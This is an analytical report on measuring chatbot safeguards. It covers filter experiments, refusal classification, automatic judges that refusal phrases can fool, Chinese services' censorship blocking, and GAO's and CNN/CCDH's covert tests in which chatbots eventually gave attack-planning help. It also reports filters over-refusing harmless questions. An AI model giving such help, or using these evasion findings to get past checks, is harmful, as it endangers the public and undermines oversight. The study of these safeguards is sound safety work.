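The filter's share shows which part of the system refused a request, but not what would have happened without the filter, because the model might have refused the same request anyway. In the disguised-text experiment, WildGuard blocked 28% to 30% of requests, but installing it reduced harmful answers by only 9 to 20 percentage points.

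Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, compared a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without a filter. The filter was Jev, a model that estimates whatever probability a developer asks for. Here it estimated the probability that a request was harmful, and the system blocked any request that scored 50% or more.

The model answered 349 of 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, without the filter and 2 with it. On a harder set of 200 unsafe requests from XSTest, the filter reduced the number of answers from 178 to 15.

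The counts also show that a filter's share of refusals can overstate its effect. With Jev on, the filter blocked 517 of the 520 AdvBench requests and the model refused one more, so the filter made 99.8% of the refusals. Without the filter, the model had refused 171 of the 520. Jev blocked 170 of those, along with 347 requests that the model would have answered. About a third of Jev's blocks therefore replaced refusals that the model would have made anyway.

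Jev's detection probability also depended on the requests. It blocked 99.4% of the AdvBench requests but 90.5% of the unsafe XSTest ones. For someone who could recognise its blocks, one unblocked request would favour the filter's absence by 173 to 1 if it came from AdvBench and by about 11 to 1 if it came from the unsafe XSTest set. Both are strong evidence, but a tester who used the AdvBench figure for subtler requests would overstate the evidence sixteenfold.

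XSTest also contains 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the filter, refusals of these rose from 3 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). Jev blocked 24 of the 27, including the question "What is suicide?"

### Why the two conditions need the same responses

Cognetti and Krishnamachari saved one model response and one Jev score for each request, then worked out what the user would have received with the filter on and with it off. Because they did not run the system twice, random differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

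In tests by Zhang and colleagues, InternVL3 refused 75 of the 100 harmful images without a filter and 91 with WildGuard. WildGuard blocked none of them and passed every request on unchanged, so it cannot have caused the 16 extra refusals. They presumably came from differences between runs or in how the researchers scored the responses. Someone who only compared refusals before and after WildGuard was installed would have wrongly attributed all 16 to it.

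Results reconstructed from saved responses show what the filter would do if it always ran as intended. They cannot reveal faults that appear only in a live system, such as a filter that times out and lets requests through.

### Errors in counting answers and refusals

Outcomes can be recorded incorrectly even when the installed filter is known. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used software that counted a response as a refusal if it was empty or contained one of 14 typical refusal phrases. When they checked the three harmless requests that the unfiltered model had supposedly refused, they found that it had answered one, a question about pineapples joining political parties. Correcting this error would lower the two refusal rates for harmless requests from 1.2% to 0.8% and from 10.8% to 10.4%.

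The software made the opposite error more often. One of the researchers read 40 randomly chosen responses that it had recorded as answers to harmful requests, and found nothing harmful in six of them. At that rate, about 80 of the 527 answers recorded without the filter would be harmless, though with such a small sample the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 150. In this study, "answered" means only that the software found no refusal, not that the model gave harmful help.

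Errors of this size cannot explain a fall from 349 answers to 2. They matter much more in tests that journalists run, where the evidence may be only five transcripts and one harmless answer would remove a fifth of it.

### Testing the model without its filters

Many safety tests send requests directly to a model and record how often it gives a harmful answer. In a full system, a harmful exchange also has to get past any input and output filters. Xin and colleagues compared the two situations using seven models and ten published methods of getting around a model's training.

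Nearly every method could be detected by at least one of the six filters. One method drew harmful answers from a model 99% of the time when the researchers tested the model alone, but five of the six filters flagged every attempt. Xin and colleagues concluded that earlier tests of models alone may have overestimated how often such methods succeed in practice.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment cannot show how large the overestimate is for any particular product. A system that uses one filter is not protected by a different filter that would have caught the request. One of the six filters, PromptGuard, flags practically everything at that setting, so no company could use it that way.

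Another difficulty is that the study's pass rate counts every request that both filter stages let through, whether or not the model's answer was harmful. Suppose a model alone gives harmful answers to 60% of requests, and the filters let 30% of all requests through. The share of requests that end in a harmful answer reaching the user could be anywhere from zero to 30%, depending on how many of the requests that pass also get harmful answers from the model. To find that share, researchers need to record for each request both whether the filters let it through and whether the model's answer was harmful.

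A test of the model alone can also make a product look safer than it is, because companies often retrain a model for their own purposes. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,100 high-risk medical queries. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 1.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version adapted for medicine, did so for 61.2%.

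### What these experiments cannot show about commercial products

Zhang and colleagues could count blocks exactly because they had chosen the refusal message. An outsider usually doesn't know the message and has to infer which layer refused from clues such as timing and wording. The method also works only for filters that replace the whole response. It misses filters that rewrite part of an answer and teams that review accounts the next day, because neither leaves a fixed message in the response.

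The number of safeguard layers is another unknown. When Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's API, 82% to 93% of the responses to one type of request came back empty whether or not the researchers' own safeguard was on. They attributed this to a filter in the API. Their scoring counted empty responses as refusals, which would have made any safeguard they added appear almost perfect, so they left those results out of the relevant analysis. Empty responses are easy to spot, but a hidden instruction that made the model decline politely in its own words might have gone unnoticed.

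Commercial systems also change during a study. When Zhang and colleagues repeated 18 conditions on different days with the same settings, the rate of harmful answers differed by up to 10 percentage points. Google retired one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, before they could test it again. Researchers can keep a downloaded model and filter unchanged for years. This makes their results easier to check, but the setup is less like a product that its operator updates without notice.

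These experiments are useful mostly as counterexamples. One system produced 91 refusals and no blocks, which proves that a system can have a high refusal rate while its filter does nothing. A system can also answer harmful requests when its filter is working, since one filter stopped every harmful text but no harmful image. The experiments don't show how often either happens in products on sale. Finding out would take a sample of real products in which someone with inside access had checked what each safeguard reads and whether it was running.

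## What responses reveal about the safeguard behind them

The form of a commercial chatbot's refusal gives an outsider some clues about which part of the system produced it.

### Error, canned and generated refusals

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) sort refusals into three types and assume that each comes from a particular layer.

| Type | How the researchers recognise it | Assumed source |
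| --- | --- | --- |
| Error refusal | The app or API returns a moderation error instead of a response | A filter |
| Canned refusal | Exactly the same refusal text appears in at least *n* responses | A filter that substitutes a prewritten message |
| Generated refusal | A separate model judges the response to be a refusal, and its text appears fewer than *n* times | The model's own training |

The rule for canned refusals relies on randomness in language models' output. A model that declines many different questions will usually vary its wording, but a filter with a prewritten message repeats it word for word.

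Noels and colleagues applied this scheme to 14 systems from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel. They asked each system "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages the system supported. A judge model compared each response with the person's Wikipedia page and labelled it a match, a mismatch or a refusal. Refusals made up 3.3% of the 156,486 responses.

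All 14 systems gave model-generated refusals. Only DeepSeek and two versions of Google's Gemini returned errors. Two Russian systems, GigaChat and YandexGPT, gave canned refusals, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, though rarely. The Russian systems refused most often in Russian and on questions about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others.

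If the assumptions are right, filters acted in six of the 14 systems. The other eight may still have had filters, because a filter for weapons or harassment would not block a question about a politician.

The researchers made only one partial check of their assumptions. They took requests that had already been sent to Gemini with its adjustable filters off and repeated them with the filters at their default setting. Errors became far more common, as expected if filters cause them. But the two sets of responses also came from different versions of Gemini, so the filters may not explain the whole increase. The researchers had no such comparison for canned refusals, and they acknowledge that the threshold between canned and generated refusals may be ambiguous.

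### Where five Chinese services block

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) wrote 80 politically sensitive questions and put each one to five chat services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. They ran the full set five times in March 2025, recording the data that reached their browser as well as what appeared on the screen.

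The order in which data arrived showed roughly where a block had happened. If a service rejected a question before searching the web or starting an answer, the researchers recorded an input block. If search results arrived but no answer followed, they placed the block after the search. If part of an answer arrived before the service stopped or replaced it, they recorded an output block.

| Service | Versions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Where the blocks happened |
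| --- | --- | --- |
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | 79% at the answer, 21% during or after the search |
| Kimi | 117 | 53% at the answer, 32% after the search, 16% at the question |
| DeepSeek | 88 | 62% at the answer, the rest at the question or after the search |
| Qwen | 62 | 74% at the question, 26% at the answer |
| Doubao | 14 | 89% at the question, 11% at the answer |

Users could not always see these differences. DeepSeek's input blocks carried no warning and looked the same on screen as its output blocks or the model's refusals. When Qwen blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?", the message reported a connection problem before mentioning inappropriate content, so a tester who noted only the first part would have recorded a technical fault.

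Wording was also an unreliable guide to whether a refusal came from the filter or the model. Doubao's filter message translates as "Sorry, I can't answer your question", and one of the refusals that the researchers attribute to Doubao's model begins "I can't answer this question." A pop-up notice suggesting a change of subject distinguished the filter message, but a tester who saved only the chat text would have no record of it.

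The study also casts doubt on the rule that identical text comes from a filter, since a model can evidently learn to repeat a stock phrase exactly. DeepSeek gave one refusal 36 times in the same words, and Ablove and colleagues attribute it to the model because it arrived as a complete, normal answer with no sign of a block. Depending on the value of *n*, the rule could have classified all 36 as canned and attributed them to a filter.

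Repeating a question gave better evidence of which safeguard produced the response. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all five runs. Output blocks were much less consistent. Counting each service separately, 349 questions triggered an output block at least once, but only 29 triggered one in every run. Questions that the model itself refused were refused in about three of the five runs.

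A refusal that appears in every run is more likely to come from an input filter. One that appears only in some runs could come from an output filter or from the model, because both depend on an answer that changes from run to run. So when the safeguard is an output filter, a tester can learn more by sending the same request five times than by sending it once.

### Why one service uses several mechanisms

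Each layer checks different material. An input filter can reject a question about the 1989 killings in Tiananmen Square, as four of the five services did in Chinese. It is less able to catch an ordinary question that has a sensitive answer. Baidu-Chat often blocked its own answers about the sources of tension between the United States and China, which tended to bring up territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Web search results may also introduce prohibited material that appears in neither the question nor the model's training data.

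The model's training also controls its answers too inconsistently for companies that must obey strict laws. Qwen was asked five times in Simplified Chinese why the former foreign minister Qin Gang was dismissed. One answer was that he had not been dismissed and had moved in a normal rotation of officials. The other four described his dismissal and the reports of an affair. Ablove and colleagues argue that companies add separate filters because of this unreliability.

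Identifying one safeguard does not rule out others. A tester who asked DeepSeek only questions that its model declined could correctly report that the model had refused them. But the tester would be wrong to conclude that the service had no filter, because DeepSeek also blocked questions, search results and answers.

The researchers could not see inside the companies' servers, so they had to infer some of their labels. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sent explicit error codes, but for Doubao and Baidu-Chat the researchers had to combine indirect signs. In Baidu-Chat, for example, an output block looked like an answer that the browser had failed to display in full. They ruled out a slow browser because the same questions repeatedly produced the effect. Their method would also miss a filter that recorded a question and let it through.

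### Whether recognising blocks can establish absence

*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that tests from outside a system could detect with 100% accuracy whether it had a filter, and could distinguish filter blocks from model refusals with an average F1 score of 98%. An F1 score combines the share of responses labelled as blocks that were blocks with the share of actual blocks that were labelled as such, and is high only if both are high.

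Suppose a tester applies an equally accurate method to the homework chatbot and finds no sign that a filter blocked anything. The detection probability *d* is *b*, the chance that a working filter blocks a request in the test, multiplied by *c*, the chance that the method recognises the block. If *b* is 0.3, improving *c* from 0.7 to 0.98 raises *d* from 0.21 to 0.29, but even a perfect method can't raise *d* above *b*. For a filter in detect-only mode, or one that doesn't read messages from the phone app, *b* is zero and so is *d*. If the system silently switches to another model, there is also no refusal to classify.

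Model refusals also make an output filter harder to detect. When the model declines a request, the filter receives only the refusal, which it should let through. If the tester sends 100 forbidden requests and the model refuses 90, the output filter has only 10 chances to block anything harmful. If it blocks nothing in those 10, the 95% upper limit on its blocking rate is 26%. For an input filter, which would have checked all 100 requests, the limit with no blocks would be 3%.

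Accurate classification supports a narrower claim, that the refusals in the test came from the model. This can correct a report that attributes the model's refusals to a filter, as in Zhang and colleagues' image tests. To conclude that the product has no filter, the tester also needs evidence that a filter would have blocked some of these requests.

### A refusal detector that measured length

A detector can also get a high score by relying on the wrong clue. The preprint *The Kernel Blindness Hypothesis* examines whether someone who cannot see a model's text could tell a refusal from an answer by monitoring the computer that runs the model. Its detector used records of operating system and graphics processor activity, and reached an AUC of at least 0.93 on Llama 3.1 8B. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher score than a randomly chosen answer, so 0.5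 is no better than guessing.

The detector had learned to measure response length. Longer responses take more computation, and refusals and answers typically differ in length. When the researchers compared only refusals and answers with the same number of tokens (the small units of text a model produces one at a time), the AUC fell to about 0.50, which is chance level. They found the same result with Gemma and Mistral models of similar size. The models' internal activity still distinguished safe from unsafe contexts, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.89, but this difference was not visible from the operating system or the graphics processor.

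The negative result applies to small models that each ran on a single graphics processor and handled one request at a time, but response length could confound many other tests. Suppose the education company tells its homework chatbot to keep every reply to two sentences. A detector that relied on length would find little difference between answers and refusals, even if it had scored above 0.9 on a chatbot that writes long essays.

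Testers who use delay or wording to identify a filter can mistake a model's refusal for a filter's block. A filter that blocks a request before the model starts will often respond quickly, but so will a model that writes one short sentence. A fair test of any such clue would compare blocks and model refusals of the same length, then try the clue on a product that wasn't used to develop it.

### Responses between refusal and compliance

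A tester has to decide whether a response is a refusal before asking where the refusal came from. *WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the WildGuard filter, gave human annotators nine categories for making this decision. The table illustrates most of them with responses to the pupil who asks for a rhyme mocking a classmate's weight.

| Category | Counts as a refusal? | Example |
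| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct refusal | Yes | The chatbot declines to write the rhyme |
| Redirecting refusal | Yes | It declines and suggests a rhyme about friendship |
| Selective refusal | Yes | Asked for the rhyme and a spelling list, it supplies only the list |
| Complete compliance | No | It writes the rhyme without reservation |
| Refusal then compliance | No | It declines, then writes the rhyme anyway |
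| Disclaimer compliance | No | It writes the rhyme and adds that bullying hurts |
| Hidden compliance | No | It includes the mocking lines in a story |
| Incorrect compliance | No | It writes a rhyme that mocks nobody and shows no sign of declining |
| Correction compliance | No | Asked for a fictional character's social security number, it replies that the character has none |

Testers can easily miss a refusal that redirects the request. If a chatbot asked for an unkind rhyme says "Let's write something kind instead!" and produces four lines about friendship, a tester who only checks whether a rhyme appeared will record the request as answered and the safeguard as missing, even though it worked.

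Incorrect compliance, where the reply is neither a refusal nor harmful, is harder to interpret. Training may have led the model to tone the rhyme down, or the model may have just written a bad one. A tester who records refusal and harmfulness separately will notice these cases, but can't tell from those labels what caused them.

People disagree about these labels too. Three annotators labelled each of 1,725 pairs of requests and responses. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.50 on whether it was harmful. A claim that a chatbot answered a request is therefore easier to check than a claim that its answer was harmful.

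A system can also follow a restriction without refusing to answer. Noels and colleagues looked for answers that left out an accusation or achievement mentioned by at least 80% of the systems. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but had a high rate of such omissions. The evidence is thin, because the systems reached that level of agreement about alleged crimes for only 9 of 57 figures born in China. Wenxiaoyan also wrote shorter answers than most systems, which may explain some of its omissions.

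### Errors by automatic judges

Researchers use software to label responses when there are too many to read by hand, as with a set of 156,486. The simplest kind searches for typical refusal phrases. Rao and colleagues tested a list of such phrases in 2024 on responses to XSTest requests, and its F1 score for detecting refusals was 71%. Two models, GPT-4 and WildGuard, scored 98% and 93%. On the researchers' own test set, GPT-4 scored 92% and WildGuard 89%, so a labeling tool's accuracy on one set of responses may not hold for another.

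The judge used by Noels and colleagues made at least one clear mistake. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two prominent people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judge labelled this a refusal. When the researchers misspelled a person's name, Mistral described the limits of its training data. The judge labelled that a refusal too, but a model that doesn't recognise a name may not be applying any safeguard.

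Newer judges make a more systematic error. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined nine filters that researchers can also use as judges, and found that a refusal phrase in a harmful response could change a filter's verdict from harmful to harmless even though the harmful content remained.

WildGuard had the largest problem. It correctly flagged 67% of 282 harmful responses in their original form. Adding at least one of three refusal phrases reversed the verdict for 38% of the 282, more than half of those it had flagged. Three neutral sentences added the same way did so for less than 1%. The refusal phrases also led WildGuard to relabel 52% of the harmful responses as refusals.

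The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training data included 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "unharmful", so a filter could learn to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe. In two filters trained on more varied examples of safe responses, refusal language changed the verdict on only about 5% of the harmful responses, hardly more than neutral sentences did.

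These percentages don't show how often judges err in ordinary tests, because Feng and colleagues inserted the phrases themselves. But mixed responses also occur naturally. Zhang and colleagues found that the model declined and then partly complied in about 5% of their responses. A judge that labels such responses as refusals makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

### How a 10% refusal rate can look like zero

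Two error rates determine how far a judge distorts the result. Let *r* be the true refusal rate, *s* the share of real refusals that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of answers that it wrongly labels as refusals. The observed rate is

observed = *r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose the homework chatbot refuses 10% of forbidden requests, usually by suggesting another topic. The tester's software searches for phrases such as "I cannot". It detects only 5% of the refusals, because the rest contain no such phrase, and it mislabels 0.1% of the answers as refusals. The observed refusal rate is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.6%.

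| Judge | Refusals recognised | Answers mislabelled as refusals | Observed rate if the true rate is 10% | Observed rate if the true rate is 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phrase list that misses most redirections (hypothetical) | 5% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Phrase list that misses half of all refusals (hypothetical) | 50% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| Average of five filters tested by Feng and colleagues | 98.9% | 13.9% | 22.4% | 13.9% |

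The filters in the last row had the opposite problem, missing almost no refusals but mislabelling many answers as refusals. At these error rates, a chatbot that never refused would appear to refuse about one request in seven. The figures come from a general test set and might be quite different for a homework chatbot.

With the first phrase list, a test of 100 requests would have a 55% chance of finding no refusals at all. The tester might then apply the rule of three and report that the chatbot refuses at most 3% of such requests, when it really refuses 10%. The 3% limit applies to refusals that the software recognises. To get a limit on the true rate, the tester has to solve the formula for *r*:

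*r* = (observed − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With the limit of 3%, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 59%. The result is therefore consistent with a chatbot that refuses more than half of the requests, even though it seemed to rule out anything more than rare refusals.

This correction works only if the tester knows the judge's error rates for this chatbot, and finding them requires someone to read and label some of its responses. In this example, a tester who read 30 responses chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one refusal, which would expose the problem.

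## Covert tests of products on sale

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does audits for Congress, secretly tested whether four popular chatbots would help plan violent attacks. GAO's report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released that November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused some requests, but all eventually supplied information that could help an attacker.

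### One test for each chatbot

The investigators chose the four most used products as of April 2026. After consulting experts, they chose two scenarios, one about causing mass casualties and the other about causing economic harm through the electrical grid. They randomly assigned two products to each scenario and labelled the four Platforms A to D. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), GAO has not disclosed which product each letter stands for or what the investigators typed, because it does not want to help others repeat the tests.

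Random assignment prevented anyone from giving a favoured product the easier scenario, but four tests were too few to balance out other differences. If Platform A had held out longer than Platform C, the cause could have been the product, the scenario or luck.

Each product supplied usable information in under 12 hours, although GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. The investigators checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. IBTimes UK reports that they judged the resulting plans "largely viable" despite errors such as inaccurate maps. They changed some checks for safety and did not try every instruction. The checks therefore support the claim that the information could help someone plan an attack, but not that the attack would succeed.

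Few testers do this much to establish that an answer was harmful, a question on which Rao and colleagues' annotators often disagreed.

### Safeguards that acted but were not enough

GAO states that its prompts triggered safeguards, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspensions, on every product. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* adds that both products in the mass-casualty scenario refused at first, and that one product in the grid scenario refused a request before answering it.

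These results show that all four products had some safeguards. The investigators got past them with techniques that GAO calls common, so the safeguards were insufficient, at least against people who kept trying for hours.

The tests don't show which safeguards each product had. GAO's summary table puts denials, removals and suspensions in a single row, and a denial could come from the model or from a filter. That row can't be used to check a claim that, for example, Platform B had no filter and relied entirely on its model's training.

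In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh describes a discussion with one company about more than 300 of the investigators' prompts. The company said that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals, and a third redirections towards something less harmful. It was probably OpenAI, whose written reply to GAO concerns 325 responses. If so, ChatGPT's safeguards visibly intervened more than 200 times, though they still failed the test.

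OpenAI found that three of the 325 responses fell short of its own policies, so the safeguards worked more than 99% of the time when measured by response. But an attacker doesn't need most requests to succeed, and GAO counted the whole investigation as one test. Both counts can be accurate, and reporting only one would be misleading.

Several things could explain how the investigators got a usable plan when only three responses were bad. Those three may have been enough. Or the plan may have drawn on many answers that OpenAI's policies permit, each harmless when read alone. A filter that checked each answer separately could then have classified every one correctly and still let the plan through. Some of the details may also have come from outside ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators assembled the plans from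 the chatbots' responses, outside sources and their own experience.

OpenAI objected that GAO had not consistently separated these contributions. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. That reply is enough to support the claim that the safeguards let harmful information through, but it does not establish how much of the plan was ChatGPT's work.

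### A suspended account and missing messages

Two kinds of event were harder to interpret. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing ended. IBTimes UK reports that two others removed parts of the investigators' chat histories, and that the auditors could not determine whether these removals were safety measures or errors. According to Scripps News, both products in the grid scenario withdrew information they had already given. If these are the same removals, the suspended account was for one of the two products in the mass-casualty scenario.

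The suspension was probably a safeguard that acted outside the channel the investigators were measuring. They would not have recorded it if they had stopped checking the account once they had the information. GAO counts account suspension as a safeguard, but the timing alone doesn't show what prompted this one. An automated system could have flagged the conversation, or a person could have reviewed it days later. Companies also suspend accounts for reasons unrelated to harmful content, such as payment problems.

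Whatever the reason, the suspension came after the investigators had obtained the information, but it might still have hindered a real attacker who needed the chatbot again. A company might also prevent an attack by reporting such a user to the police, even after its chatbot had answered, and a transcript would not show that either.

The other three accounts are weaker evidence. The companies may have had no monitoring, or their monitoring may have missed the conversations. A reviewer may also have read the conversations and decided not to act, perhaps because the user looked like a tester.

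The missing messages could fit two of the six explanations from the start of this report. If a safety system removed them, a safeguard detected the content but acted late. The cause could also be a software error, in which case their removal is not evidence about safeguards, and the original answers got through for some other reason.

Which passages disappeared would help show whether a safety system or an error had removed them. If a tenth of the passages in a chat history were harmful, an error that deleted one at random would remove a harmful one 10% of the time, whereas a safety system that worked well would do so almost every time. A deleted passage would therefore be nearly ten times as likely to be harmful if a safety system had removed it as if an error had. The ratio would be lower if errors tended to affect long replies or images and most of the harmful passages were of that kind.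 A second account with equally long but harmless conversations would help to show how often messages vanish by accident.

GAO's finding that every product had safeguards holds despite this uncertainty, because all four also refused requests outright. But the uncertainty affects how much credit two of the companies deserve for acting afterwards. Even a deliberate removal would not have protected anyone from a user who had already copied the text.

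### Too few tests to rank the products

Anthropic objected to comparing products that had been tested on different scenarios. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed. GAO also accepted that the tests captured one point in time and involved too few trials for statistical significance.

The rule of three has a counterpart for tests that always succeed. After one success in one attempt, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is only 5%, because an investigation with a 5% chance of success would still succeed on its first attempt one time in 20. A single test therefore proves that Platform A could fail, but gives very little information about how often a similar investigation would get the same result.

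If the average success rate across the four products were below 47%, four independent tests would all succeed less than 5% of the time. The four results together are therefore fairly strong evidence that these products as a group were vulnerable to this kind of investigation, although each result alone is weak evidence about its product. The results cannot be used to rank the products, because all four tests had the same outcome.

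Because GAO withheld the details, the companies also have difficulty checking the findings. Anthropic asked GAO for more information so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards. Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026), a Romanian report relaying CBS News coverage, states that Anthropic could not verify the results but did not dispute that a determined user could obtain dangerous content. GAO had a good reason to keep the prompts out of a public document, but sharing them privately with each company would carry much less risk and let someone other than GAO test the results.

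### No comparison with an ordinary internet search

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no baseline, a measure of what the same people could have found without AI. Without one, the tests cannot measure uplift, which is how much a tool adds to what its user could already do. GAO acknowledged that a controlled comparison would be useful but replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work, according to IBTimes UK.

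That reply is hard to reconcile with GAO's own web page for the report, where GAO states that the information was not new but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months. GAO measured only the time taken with chatbots. For a comparison, it would have needed a similar team working on the same scenarios with a search engine and no chatbot. The claim about weeks or months may well be right, but it is a judgement rather than a test result.

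The baseline matters for deciding how much harm a safeguard failure could cause, but GAO doesn't need it to decide whether the safeguards failed. A company may forbid its chatbot to give information that anyone can find in a library. OpenAI's published rules, which FedScoop quotes from the company's reply, call for refusal when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. Google's policy forbids users to generate content that enables dangerous activities that would cause real harm. A chatbot breaks rules like these if it helps someone who is clearly planning an attack, even if the information it gives is public.

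### Paid American accounts

SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, replied that it applies different moderation policies to different users, and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower-risk than free or foreign ones. If Grok's moderation is stricter for those other users, GAO tested one of its more permissive configurations. A free account abroad might have received more refusals, or the same refusals and an earlier suspension.

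The statement limits how far the Grok result applies, but it is a weak defence. The scenarios concerned attacks in American cities, and a person planning one could easily have a paid American account. SpaceXAI's reply, as the press describes it, also gave no test results for other accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference is.

GAO could have learned more by sending the same requests from a free account and a paid one. If Grok had blocked the requests only on the free account, the investigators would have known that it had a safeguard able to catch them and that the company did not apply it to paying users. That would have supported a more serious accusation.

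### What a replay on a newer model can show

All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of these names cover several models, so the list does not fully identify which models the investigators used. The companies' reply is a fair reason not to treat the results as current, but it doesn't contradict what GAO found in the spring.

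OpenAI also reran the requests behind the 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported that Astra generally gave more refusals and safer alternatives, and refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. GAO did not independently verify these results.

The replay is evidence about Astra. It cannot show that ChatGPT's safeguards were adequate in the spring, and in one respect it counts against them. OpenAI named three responses that fell short of its policies, so for at least those three, we can rule out the explanation that the policy allowed the answer.

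The result for the three requests is weak evidence even of improvement. OpenAI chose them because each had produced a bad answer once, and a chatbot's answers vary from run to run. If the spring version gave a bad answer to each request one time in ten, repeating all three on that same version would produce no bad answers 73% of the time. If it gave a bad answer half the time, the figure would be 12.5%. To show that the change of model made the difference, OpenAI would need to send each request many times to both versions.

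A replay also differs from the original conversation, in which the investigators could read each answer before deciding what to ask next. If Astra refuses the fifth request, the sixth may make no sense, whereas a real user would have asked something else. Leaving ChatGPT's old answers in the conversation keeps the later requests coherent, but Astra is then responding to a history it did not write. Those answers might make the harmful purpose more obvious and lead to a refusal, or they might encourage Astra to continue in the same way. A fresh covert test would be a better check on the improvement, because the new investigators could adapt to Astra as the first ones adapted to its predecessor.

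Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told ABC News it uses monitoring, human review and enforcement to deal with misuse. Replaying saved requests tests none of these unless the company also runs the requests through its review process.

### Ten chatbots and teenage accounts

An earlier investigation by the news network CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, covered more products. They tested ten chatbots in November and December 2025, using teenage accounts and 18 scenarios involving violence, and published the results in March 2026. Of over 700 responses, about 75% gave actionable help and 12% discouraged violence. The results differed between products.

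If 75% of responses gave actionable help and 12% discouraged violence, at least 13% did neither. Some of these may have been plain refusals, which show a safeguard working even if they contain no advice against violence. The 12% figure may therefore understate how often a safeguard acted.

The overall figures are also a poor guide to any one chatbot, because results could have varied widely between products. The 700 responses came from ten chatbots, or about 70 each, and 12% of them, or 84, discouraged violence. In principle, a single chatbot that discouraged violence every time could account for most of the 84, while the other nine almost never did so.

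The investigation concluded that the guardrails exist and that most companies choose not to use them. The first claim is convincing if it means that companies know how to build a chatbot that responds better, since some of the products did. But this doesn't show that the other companies had a working safeguard and left it off. "Choose" implies a decision, and the six explanations for an answered request have different implications for whether the company made one.

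| Explanation for the help given | Did the company choose not to use a guardrail? |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguard exists | Yes, if it considered building one and decided not to |
| Off or misconfigured | Yes if deliberate, no if someone made a mistake |
| Does not cover this input or product | Only if the company knew about the gap and left it |
| Missed the request | No, it used a guardrail that failed |
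| Acted elsewhere or only recorded | No if a reviewer acted later; yes if it chose only to record |
| Permitted or harmless | It chose a lax policy, or had nothing to block |

The transcripts alone cannot show which of these rows is correct, but they make some more plausible than others. If a chatbot helped in nearly every scenario, occasional misses by an otherwise accurate filter are an unlikely explanation. It is more likely that the safeguard was missing, turned off or not reading these messages, or that the policy allowed the answers. If a chatbot helped in half of the scenarios and refused in the rest, it clearly had some safeguard, and imperfect detection becomes more likely.

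For the teenage accounts, a company might have had a stricter mode for young users that was on but did not cover questions about violence, which would be a gap in its policy. It might equally have failed to apply the policy because a fault in its age checks made it treat the accounts as adult.

Comparing products gives the accusation its best support. When one company's chatbot refuses most requests of this kind, its competitors can't easily argue that refusing them is impossible. They could still argue that it would make their chatbots refuse too many harmless requests. Answering that argument requires refusal rates for matched harmless requests, such as a pupil's questions for a history essay about an assassination. If the stricter chatbot answered those normally, the other companies would have little excuse. Showing that a company had made a deliberate choice would still require evidence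 of what its staff knew and decided.

The investigation also compared products less precisely than the number of responses suggests. Over 700 responses across ten chatbots and 18 scenarios come to about four for each combination, and answers within one scenario are likely to be similar. If their correlation is 0.5, the correction for near-duplicate prompts reduces 70 responses per product to about 28 independent trials. The margin of error on a 75% rate is then about 16 percentage points, compared with 10 if all 70 were independent. A chatbot that helped 95% of the time would still be clearly different from one that helped 40% of the time, but a difference between 70% and 80% could easily be due to chance.

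### How the length of a test changes the ranking

Collecting four responses per scenario is a very different test from holding a conversation for several hours. Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun*, an Albanian news report on the GAO tests, states that the investigators' prepared opening questions produced nothing harmful but their follow-up questions did. If that is right, the investigators would have reported that all four chatbots were safe if they had stopped after the prepared questions.

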